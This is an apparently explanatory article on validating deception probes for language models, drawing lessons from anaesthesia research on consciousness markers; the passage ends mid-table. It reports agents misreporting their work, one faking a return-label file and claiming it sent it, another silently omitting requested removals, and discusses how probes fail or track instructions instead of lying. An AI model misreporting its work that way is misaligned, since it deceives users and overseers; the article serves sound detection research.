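# Using controlled interventions to validate internal-state detectors in neural networks

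## Internal-state detectors and the problem of checking them

An internal-state detector measures a neural network's internal activity as it runs and returns a score for the presence of some state. AI safety researchers care most about states that a language model's text can hide, especially deception. If a detector gives a high score to an answer that looks innocent, either the answer is a lie that no reader could have spotted or the detector is wrong. Nobody can observe the state directly to find out which.

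Sometimes a log of a model's actions can show that its report is misleading. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave everyday tasks to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. One task was to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The attachment was unreadable, and one agent told the user so. Another created a text file, gave it the original file's name, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. A user reading only the report would not notice the substitution, but the log shows it. The log covers only what the agent did, however, and Zhang and colleagues judge whether a report misleads, not whether the agent intended it to. There may be no such record for checking whether a model is concealing a goal.

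Another approach is to induce the state deliberately and check whether the detector's score changes accordingly. Anaesthesia researchers used drugs to test markers of consciousness this way. Researchers can intervene far more precisely on a neural network than on a brain, but it is hard to know whether an intervention has produced the intended state.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers updates each list using the lists for earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations and are written as a vector h. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that many deception researchers use, has 80 layers, with 8,192 activations per token at each layer. The activations are unlabeled, so a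 researcher has to learn from examples which combination of them goes with lying.

A probe is a classifier that learns this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as a map from a model's internal representations to some property of interest. Most deception probes are linear and compute

s = w · h + b

The probe computes a score s by multiplying each activation in h by a weight in w, adding up the products and adding a constant b. To find w and b, researchers collect texts with a label y, +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, run them through the language model and record h. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, to make the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) as small as possible. This quantity is about 0.05 for a lie that scores +3 and 3.05 for a lie that scores −3, so training pushes the scores of lies up and those of honest answers down. *Telling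 FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses this method with a scaling factor on h.

An even simpler probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets w to the average activation over deceptive examples minus the average over honest ones. Either way, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The probe can score every token, so researchers usually score a whole answer by taking the mean or maximum of its token scores.

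Linear probes differ mainly in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight published probes, ranging from one built on a single question ("Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no) to one trained on 129,776 chat responses. Some detectors do not read activations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also tested a second language model that reads the first model's written reasoning, and a classifier that uses how strongly a model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions.

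### From a score to an alarm

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which a detector raises an alarm. The true positive rate, or hit rate, is the share of lies above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers above it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest answers at or below the threshold. For example, if five lies score 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and five honest answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, a threshold of 5.5 gives a hit rate of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and a balanced accuracy of 80%.

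| Alarm above | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 6.5 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 9.5 | 20% | 0% | 60% |

A further measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random lie outscores a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, ranking every lie above every honest answer gives 1, and the reverse gives 0. Here the lie scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs (the exception is the lie at 5 and the honest answer at 6), so AUROC is 0.96 in every row of the table. A detector can therefore rank cases almost perfectly and still miss four lies in five if its threshold is too high, or flag four honest answers in five if it is too low.

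Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to find false claims in agents' reports. It reached an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it detected only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. It detected 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false alarm rates are per turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if errors were independent, a 5% rate would set off an alarm in more than half of honest runs of that length. The probe also used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the agents' transcripts. It therefore detects a property of how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the transcript, which may or may not match the agent's own state.

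Few examples of lies have trustworthy labels, so researchers often set a detector's threshold using ordinary harmless text. Small mistakes in this step can change the main result. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known probe with a hit rate of 96% at 1% false alarms on a role-playing test. The released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector judged whole answers by their average score. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and corrected this, the hit rate on the same test fell to 73.2%.

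### Ways to induce a state

The easiest intervention is to change the prompt. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions and asked each one again under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), one encouraging honesty and the other encouraging lying. They wrote 64 system prompts of each kind for the test. Because the wording changes along with the model's internal state, a detector may respond to the wording instead.

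Researchers can also keep the input text fixed and change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, so that h becomes h + αv. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a vector from a single pair of prompts can steer a model reasonably well. Ablation removes the component of h along v. If v has length one, h becomes h − (v · h)v. Both methods can push activations to values that the model would never reach by itself.

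The most lasting change is to the weights, the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes, and it requires further training. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some property so that they can study that property. One of Cooney and colleagues' organisms treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine verb forms when asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's gender.

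The bakery sentence also illustrates a manipulation check, which is separate evidence that an intervention changed the state it targeted. A model that had learnt only to recite a denial would not be expected to use the feminine form.

### Lies, deception and intent

Researchers use these words in narrower senses than everyday speech. A lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it is false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have changed the model's belief, or taught it to make the claim by reflex, without any belief about it.

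Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. This adds a requirement of intent to the definition of lying, since the model must produce the words because of what the reader will come to believe. Either can therefore occur without the other. A model that gives a wrong trivia answer at the user's request states a known falsehood but deceives nobody. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals the user had also requested, and then reported only the additions. An omission like that can mislead without any false statement for a lie detector to catch. As a partial remedy, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and running the detector on its answers.

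Intent is the hardest of these to establish. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learnt that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Observers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming motives such as hunger or fear, but they are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

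What counts as ground truth, meaning a label that researchers obtain independently of the detector under test, depends on whether they define the target as lying or strategic deception. Lying requires evidence of what the model holds to be true, and strategic deception also requires evidence of its aim. Researchers dispute whether any deception induced so far meets the standard for strategic deception.

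### What a probe reads

High accuracy on labelled examples shows that something in the activations correlates with the labels, but not what that something is. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers that models gave as ordinary assistants and false answers that the same models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. One probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862. When they placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The drop makes sense because the probe's honest and dishonest training examples contained the same factual statements and differed only in the instruction before them. Other probes are also sensitive to prompts. Across 2,000 deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance,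 more than the training data, the layer or the method of combining token scores.

The worry is older than deception probes. Neuroscientists trained classifiers on brain activity before machine learning researchers applied the idea to artificial networks, and they called one of its pitfalls "decoding from the retina". Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that a strong enough classifier might identify objects from the retina's signals even though the retina does not itself recognise objects.

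Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for one version of the problem. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed random tag that could only be memorised. They called the gap between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags was weak evidence about ELMo.

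A network can also contain information that it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test which information a model uses. A probe on BERT, another early language model, could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information specifically.

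Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. This standard is too lenient for deception probes. Random labels expose a probe that memorises, but a probe that detects the instruction to lie would pass, because the activations do encode that instruction. A better control holds the suspect feature fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position in a chain of reasoning by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, and von Klinski and colleagues do it for the instruction by using a shared prompt. Ablation is also a limited test of detectors, because a by-product of lying that the model never uses could still be a reliable sign of lying.

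Researchers hold three broad views on whether interventions can close this gap. The most hopeful is that a detector can be trusted if its score follows the state across different ways of inducing it, the score does not change when only the surroundings do, and separate checks confirm that the state did change. Sceptics, drawing on arguments like those of Smith and colleagues, reply that the comparison with anaesthesia fails because patients can report afterwards whether they were conscious, whereas nobody has equally independent evidence that a model was deceiving. A third, more practical view, close to what Cooney and colleagues call the "weak hope", is that a detector of something merely correlated with lying is still useful, provided that auditors use it alongside other evidence.

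## How anaesthesia research tested markers of consciousness

Doctors usually judge whether people are conscious by whether they respond, for instance by squeezing a hand when asked. This test misses people who are conscious but cannot respond. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but may only be able to communicate with their eyes, and some surgical patients regain awareness while paralysed. Doctors can instead look for a brain response to spoken instructions, but *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* notes that conscious patients may still fail this test if they cannot hear, pay attention or understand language. Researchers therefore wanted a marker of consciousness, a brain measurement that would show whether a person was having any experience, including a dream.

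Like the designers of deception detectors, anaesthesia researchers could not directly observe the state they wanted to detect, but they could change it. In *What anaesthesia reveals about human brains and consciousness*, Luppi explains why anaesthesia suits this work. Experimenters can bring a volunteer to a chosen depth of anaesthesia, hold it steady and reverse it, whereas they cannot control natural sleep as closely or undo a brain injury. They can also choose among drugs that act on different molecules in the brain. Afterwards, volunteers can describe what, if anything, they experienced.

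### The perturbational complexity index

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced the best-developed marker, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). According to the theory behind PCI, any experience is unified, which suggests that the brain areas underlying it must influence one another (integration). Each experience is also one of a vast number of possible ones, which suggests that those areas must do different things (differentiation). PCI is meant to be high only when both conditions hold.

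The measurement begins with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response as an electroencephalogram (EEG). Other brain activity obscures the response to any single pulse, so the researchers deliver about 200 pulses, roughly two seconds apart, and average the recordings.

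Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many areas. A computer model of the head therefore estimates the current at each location in the cortex, and a statistical test identifies the currents that the pulse significantly changed. This gives a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. A cell contains 1 if the pulse produced significant activity at that location and moment, and 0 otherwise.

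The last step measures how far a computer can compress the grid. The Lempel–Ziv algorithm reads a sequence of digits and cuts it whenever it completes a pattern that has not appeared before. It cuts 0101010101010101 into only three pieces: 0, 1 and the remainder, which repeats what came earlier. The sequence 0110100010111001 also contains eight 1s, but it yields seven pieces (0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and a final 1). With c as the number of pieces in the whole grid and L as the number of cells,

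PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

where H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) and p is the share of cells that contain 1. Dividing by H corrects for the amount of activity, so that PCI reflects its arrangement. A large random grid would score close to 1 and a highly repetitive one close to 0. Random noise in the brain does not inflate the score much, because averaging and the statistical test remove most activity that the pulse did not cause.

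Recordings from one volunteer show the two ways PCI can fall. While the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off responses in many areas at different times, and PCI was 0.51. During non-REM sleep early in the night, when consciousness tends to fade, the same pulse produced a brief response that stayed near the coil. A stronger pulse produced a large wave in which many areas became active together. Both sleeping responses compressed well, the first because it left most of the grid blank and the second because it filled the grid with repetition. Their PCI values were 0.21 and 0.23.

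The same pattern held across people. In 32 healthy, awake volunteers, PCI ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, and neither the site nor the strength of the pulse had a significant effect. The researchers also measured 24 of them during non-REM sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon, and PCI then ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Six volunteers on a lighter dose of propofol, who reacted only to a loud call or a gentle prod, scored between 0.34 and 0.42.

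These results left unclear whether the index measured consciousness or responsiveness, because nearly every volunteer with a low score was both unconscious and unresponsive. The one exception among the healthy volunteers was a person in REM sleep who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking. Casali and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for tests on people who were unresponsive but conscious, suggesting ketamine anaesthesia as one opportunity.

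### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Ketamine can leave people unresponsive, yet many describe vivid dreams when they wake. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) used this to separate experience from responsiveness. The researchers randomly assigned 18 healthy volunteers to propofol, xenon or ketamine, six to each. They measured PCI while the volunteers were awake, gave the drug until the volunteers no longer responded to any external stimulus, and measured PCI again with the same stimulation settings. A few minutes after each volunteer became responsive again, the researchers asked about any experiences during the anaesthesia.

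| Drug | PCI awake, mean (range) | PCI unresponsive, mean (range) | Volunteers who reported experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

All six volunteers in the ketamine group described long, vivid dreams that had nothing to do with the laboratory. One person in the xenon group had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking but could recall nothing specific. The lowest score under ketamine was higher than the highest under either other drug.

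Comparing awake people with people under propofol cannot show whether a marker tracks experience. Volunteers given propofol lose experience, stop responding and have a drug in the bloodstream, so a marker of any of these changes would appear to work. Volunteers under ketamine also have a drug in the bloodstream and do not respond, but they still have experiences. A marker of experience should therefore stay high under ketamine, while a marker of responsiveness should fall. The P3b, a late brain response to sounds that some researchers had proposed as a sign of consciousness, falls under both ketamine and propofol.

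Xenon helps to rule out the possibility that PCI only measures the size of the response to the pulse. Propofol shrank the response, cutting total activity to about 31% of its waking level, while xenon produced a large wave that spread across the cortex. PCI was low under both drugs, whereas a marker based on response size would have ranked them far apart. Xenon and ketamine both block the NMDA receptor, so blocking it cannot by itself explain why PCI stayed high under ketamine.

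The 18 matching results are still weaker evidence than they seem. Everyone on ketamine dreamed and nobody on the other drugs reported anything, so whether volunteers reported an experience depended entirely on which drug they took. Any other effect that ketamine has and the other two drugs lack could explain the results equally well. One candidate is acetylcholine, a chemical messenger whose level in the cortex rises under ketamine. A better test would compare people who had experiences with people who did not, all on the same drug.

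Changing the dose is one way to create such differences. In *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*, Arena, Juel and colleagues (2022) gave six rats ketamine and measured a variant of PCI that uses electrical rather than magnetic stimulation. At the lowest dose that stopped the rats reacting to a tail pinch, the index was only slightly below its waking level. At about twice that dose it dropped significantly, so ketamine does not keep complexity high at every dose. Rats cannot report dreams, however, and Arena and colleagues took the lower score as a sign of reduced capacity for consciousness. That inference assumes that the index is valid, so the experiment cannot also test whether it is.

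### A threshold for patients who cannot answer

This research aimed to assess people whose state of consciousness was unknown. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, started with a benchmark population of 150 people, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients, who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and the unconscious ones were non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. A threshold of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error.

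That score was perfect partly because the researchers chose the threshold that best divided these same 150 people. Casarotto and colleagues ran a harder test by applying the threshold to 38 new patients in a minimally conscious state, who show signs of purposeful behaviour only intermittently. PCI was above 0.31 in 36 of them, a hit rate of 94.7%.

They also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, who may have their eyes open but make only reflex movements. Thirteen showed no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had low scores, and nine scored above the threshold. Those nine may be conscious without being able to show it, or PCI may be wrong about them. Results from the minimally conscious patients cannot settle this, because they give only a hit rate, and the false positive rate for vegetative patients remains unknown.

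Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test in Moscow with the same PCI threshold of 0.31. The two researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the patients' diagnoses. PCI exceeded the threshold in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients. The patients were new, but the team overlapped with the original one, since Casarotto was one of the two analysts.

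Later recovery could offer some independent evidence about the high-scoring vegetative patients. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four such patients, of whom one had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. The study had no outcomes for low-scoring patients, so it could not test whether a high score predicted recovery.

### The steps of the method

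Taken together, these studies follow a procedure that some researchers hope to carry over to language models. Each step guards against a particular mistake.

1. **Change the state in several independent ways.** If a marker falls under one drug, it may be responding to a side effect of that drug. The same fall during natural sleep and under drugs with different targets is harder to explain away. The methods do need to be independent: propofol and midazolam both strengthen the inhibitory messenger GABA, so together they add less than two unrelated drugs would.

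2. **Check separately that the state changed.** The reports on waking are the manipulation check. If Sarasso and colleagues had assumed that every anaesthetised volunteer was unconscious, they would have counted the six high scores under ketamine as errors.

3. **Find a case in which behaviour and the state come apart.** Otherwise a marker of responsiveness can pass every test. Ketamine and dreaming sleep provide cases of experience without responsiveness.

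4. **Let the state return.** Recovery makes the reports possible and shows that the intervention did not do lasting damage. Ideally the marker should recover too. Sarasso and colleagues measured PCI before and during anaesthesia but not afterwards, so their experiment did not test this.

5. **Fix the threshold on known cases.** Researchers who adjust a threshold after seeing the patients' scores can make almost any marker look accurate. Casarotto and colleagues set theirs on the benchmark population, and Sinitsyn and colleagues kept it.

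6. **Apply the marker unchanged to unknown cases.** It makes sense to begin with people for whom there is some other evidence, such as the occasional purposeful movements of minimally conscious patients, before interpreting scores from people who show no such signs.

### Trust in waking reports

The procedure depends on people giving accurate reports when they wake. A report can be wrong because the person has forgotten an experience or invented one while waking up.

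Sarasso and colleagues thought it unlikely that all 12 volunteers in the propofol and xenon groups had forgotten their dreams, because they were healthy, had no memory problems, had each received only one anaesthetic, and were questioned within minutes. They also argued against the possibility that the ketamine volunteers had invented their dreams, because the dreams had a clear storyline and seemed to last a long time, and the volunteers gave the same accounts an hour later. Four volunteers also hallucinated as they woke, seeing the real room distorted, but they could distinguish this from the long dream before it.

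The case against invented reports is more convincing than the case against forgotten experiences. A detailed, stable account of a dream is good evidence that the person experienced something, but a person with nothing to report may have had no experience or may have had one and not remembered it. Good memory in ordinary life does not show that memory works under an anaesthetic, and midazolam, one of the drugs in the benchmark, is well known for preventing new memories from forming. If people have experiences under these drugs but don't remember them, PCI may be tracking the brain's ability to form memories rather than consciousness, and the results described so far would look the same.

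In *Consciousness and complexity*, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) reviewed 182 studies of brain complexity and concluded that every study comparing the presence of consciousness with its absence supported complexity measures. They counted consciousness as absent when there was no immediate report, later report or reliable behavioural sign of it. This definition treats a forgotten experience as no experience, so the same labelling error could affect all the studies without making their results disagree. More studies of the same kind would not resolve this problem.

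Such an error can also spread to new markers. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) tested measures that need no magnetic pulse on data from 15 of the volunteers in the three-drug experiment, five per drug. They took the original waking reports as ground truth. If some of those reports are wrong, a new measure can match every report and still be wrong about the volunteers who gave the mistaken ones.

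Timing is a smaller concern. A volunteer who describes a dream cannot say whether it was happening while the researchers were delivering the pulses. The long dreams under ketamine probably overlapped with the pulses, but a brief experience under propofol could have occurred outside the recording, or during it but been too short to raise the average PCI much.

Researchers who use PCI on patients must also assume that a score means the same thing in an injured brain as in a healthy one. Casali and colleagues warned that a pulse aimed at damaged cortex may produce no proper response, which would make a conscious patient look unconscious. Researchers therefore avoid damaged areas, stimulate several sites when they can, and keep the highest score. Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one site in half of their patients, and acknowledged that this may have made some of their scores too low.

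## When the markers followed the drug or the muscles

PCI stayed high in people who dreamed under ketamine without responding, but other markers did worse when researchers separated consciousness from the things that usually change with it. Many of these markers distinguished awake people from anaesthetised people almost perfectly. Their errors appeared only when researchers paralysed an awake person, switched to an unfamiliar drug, asked sedated people about their dreams, or woke an animal that was still receiving anaesthetic gas.

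### Awake and paralysed

Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant as well as an anaesthetic. If the anaesthetic wears off first, they may be awake and unable to move, so anaesthetists use monitors that estimate the anaesthetic's effect from the EEG. One widely used monitor computes the bispectral index, a number between 0 and 100, from a recording taken at the forehead. A reading below 60 should mean that the patient is anaesthetised.

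In 2015, Peter Schuller's team tested the index on ten anaesthesia providers who took muscle relaxants without anaesthetic. The newsletter *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* explains that a cuff kept the relaxant out of one arm so the volunteers could communicate. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the index fell to a median of 66 with one relaxant and 73 with another, although the EEG had lost only its muscle and eye-movement signals. The lowest readings on the two versions of the monitor were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes.

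Electrodes on the forehead pick up electrical activity from the facial muscles as well as the brain, and the index shows a person as awake only when some of that muscle activity is present. Other monitors have the same weakness. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023) played the recordings from the paralysed volunteers into a competing device, and its main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) did the same with a third device, and its index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials.

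Commercial monitors include muscle activity in their formulas, so one might expect measures from consciousness research to do better. Halder, Juel and colleagues tested this in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, using recordings of six volunteers in three conditions: awake and able to move, awake and paralysed, and paralysed under propofol sedation. A marker of awareness should stay the same between the two awake conditions, which differ in muscle activity but not in awareness. It should change between the two paralysed conditions, which should differ in awareness but not in muscle activity.

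For each measure, Halder and colleagues trained a classifier in the usual way, to distinguish people who were awake and able to move from people who were sedated and paralysed. They then tested it on five-second segments from a volunteer left out of the training data. One measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, applies the compression step of PCI to ordinary EEG, without a magnetic pulse. Its classifier separated the two training conditions almost perfectly but classified none of the segments from awake, paralysed volunteers as aware.

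Average complexity was 0.84 in volunteers who were awake and able to move, 0.62 once they were paralysed and 0.55 once they were also sedated. Paralysis alone produced about three-quarters of the drop that researchers making the usual comparison would attribute to lost awareness. Muscles emit fast, irregular signals that compress poorly, and complexity fell most at the electrodes nearest to large muscles.

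The strength of alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second, did much better, classifying 93% of the awake, paralysed segments as aware. But with only six volunteers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%, and other anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently. Halder and colleagues also could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, which weakens the evidence for alpha waves. The evidence against complexity is unaffected because the awake volunteers had not yet received a sedative. The experiment did not include PCI. Halder and colleagues think muscle activity probably affects it less, because it measures the brain's response to a pulse.

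### Responses from an unparalysed hand

The cuff in Schuller's experiment comes from the isolated forearm technique. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* recounts that Tunstall introduced the technique in the 1970s. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's arm before injecting the muscle relaxant, so the hand can still move, and then asks the patient to squeeze.

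*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients responded to commands at some point during anaesthesia, although rates varied widely between studies. In a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, about one in ten responded shortly after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. Medical Brief reports that 37 patients responded and about half of them signalled pain. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that none of them remembered the commands after surgery.

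An experiment that relied on waking reports would have counted all these patients as unconscious. It is therefore a real possibility that volunteers forget experiences they had under anaesthesia, and a marker that correctly gave such patients a high score would seem wrong. The EEG does not always identify these patients either. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* describes patients who squeezed on command while their frontal EEG showed the slow waves and alpha rhythm of adequate anaesthesia.

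A squeeze is still limited evidence about experience. It indicates that the patient heard and understood an instruction, but patients in these studies do not move on their own to alert anyone. The test also misses patients who are dreaming and unaware of the room.

### A drug outside the training data

Ketamine causes the opposite problem for the bispectral index. Most anaesthetics slow the EEG, but ketamine adds fast activity, and manufacturers calibrated their monitors largely on drugs that slow it. In one study that Chauhan and Khan describe, patients under steady propofol anaesthesia had an index near 40. Injecting 0.5 mg of ketamine per kilogram raised it to an average of 63.5, which an anaesthetist might take to mean the patient was waking. A dose of 0.2 mg per kilogram had no more effect than salt water.

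Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Cross-Anesthetic ECoG State Decoding Fails at the Decision Threshold, Not the Representation*, studied this kind of failure under controlled conditions. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of mouse brains under isoflurane, dexmedetomidine, propofol, midazolam and ketamine. Their main decoder works much like a linear probe. It combines signal strength in eight frequency bands into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means "anaesthetised". They trained it on four drugs and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each drug in turn.

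The ketamine test had five sessions with anaesthetised mice and ten with awake mice. AUROC was 0.98, meaning the anaesthetised session scored higher in 49 of the 50 possible pairs of one anaesthetised and one awake session. But all 15 sessions scored below 0.5, so the decoder labelled every session awake and its balanced accuracy was 0.50. Scores for individual two-second segments averaged 0.11 in awake mice and 0.22 under ketamine, compared with 0.76 under the other four drugs.

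This is a threshold failure, because the scores are in nearly the right order but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Zhang and Zhou moved the threshold to the 95th percentile of scores from awake mice before they received the drug. The decoder then detected four of the five anaesthetised sessions, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.85. With so few sessions, the confidence interval for that accuracy ran from 0.51 to 1.00. All five sessions came from three mice that had also supplied training data under other drugs, so the experiment tested the decoder on a new drug but not on new animals.

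After midazolam, the decoder classified mice as anaesthetised in 80% of sessions when they had regained consciousness but still had some of the drug in their bodies. The new threshold raised this error to 100%. Midazolam adds a fast rhythm to brain activity that persists after the animal wakes, and the score was responding to this effect of the drug. A recording from before the drug therefore does not reliably show what wakefulness looks like afterwards.

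The two failures overlap somewhat. A threshold chosen with labelled midazolam sessions would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.95, so the score still carried information about the animal's state, but nobody has such labels for a new drug. Zhang and Zhou also tried to remove the drug's signature, using a setup that made the midazolam error in 40% of sessions. Removing up to 20 directions learnt from the other drugs left the error at 40%, while removing the direction learnt from midazolam eliminated it, so each drug's signature had to be learnt separately.

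The midazolam errors are also easier to interpret than the ketamine ones. The mice recovering from midazolam had visibly woken. People on ketamine often dream, but a mouse can't report whether it is dreaming. A decoder that labels a mouse under ketamine awake may be wrong about its responsiveness but right that it is having an experience.

### Dreams under the same drug

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, compared people with and without experiences on the same drug, propofol, which the three-drug experiment had not done. They sedated 20 volunteers so deeply that rousing them took a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle. While the propofol was still running, they woke each volunteer up to three times and asked about any experience. In 52 awakenings, volunteers reported some experience 24 times and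 none five times, and gave no usable answer 23 times.

PCI, measured with a version of the index that uses a different scale, fell from an average of 53.6 while the volunteers were awake to 22.1 under sedation. But within sedation, it did not distinguish reports of an experience from reports of none. The estimated average was 21.7 before reports of an experience and 27.3 before reports of none, the opposite of the expected direction, though the difference was not significant. Lempel–Ziv complexity also fell under sedation and did not distinguish the reports.

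Five dreamless awakenings are too few to rule out a real difference, as Bajwa and colleagues acknowledge. The low scores before reported dreams are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on those five. If PCI tracked experience, it should have stayed closer to its waking level in these volunteers, as it did under ketamine. Timing might explain the low scores, since the PCI measurement took about ten minutes and ended a minute before the awakening, so a dream could have begun too late to affect it. But Lempel–Ziv complexity was measured in the final minute, and its average before reports of an experience (0.278) was still closer to the average before reports of none (0.270) than to that of awake volunteers with their eyes closed (0.309). This makes the timing explanation less likely.

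A study of sleep gave a similar result. In *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, researchers woke people from the second stage of non-REM sleep and collected 99 reports. EEG complexity did not differ significantly between awakenings with and without dreams.

The frequent dreams in Bajwa and colleagues' study also make the earlier three-drug experiment harder to interpret. None of the six volunteers on propofol in that experiment reported an experience, but they were more deeply anaesthetised and answered questions only after recovering responsiveness. They may have had fewer experiences or forgotten more of them.

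### Awake with the anaesthetic still running

An anaesthetised animal differs from an awake one in its state and in having an anaesthetic in its brain. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) separates these two differences by analysing recordings of rats that woke while still breathing the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane. Carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, woke these rats when delivered to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Other rats received carbachol in the parietal cortex, further back, and did not wake.

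The table gives averages for coherence, which is how closely fast signals from different parts of the cortex match, and for the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the frontal EEG.

| Condition | Coherence, prefrontal group | Complexity, prefrontal group | Coherence, parietal group | Complexity, parietal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, before the gas | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Sevoflurane | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
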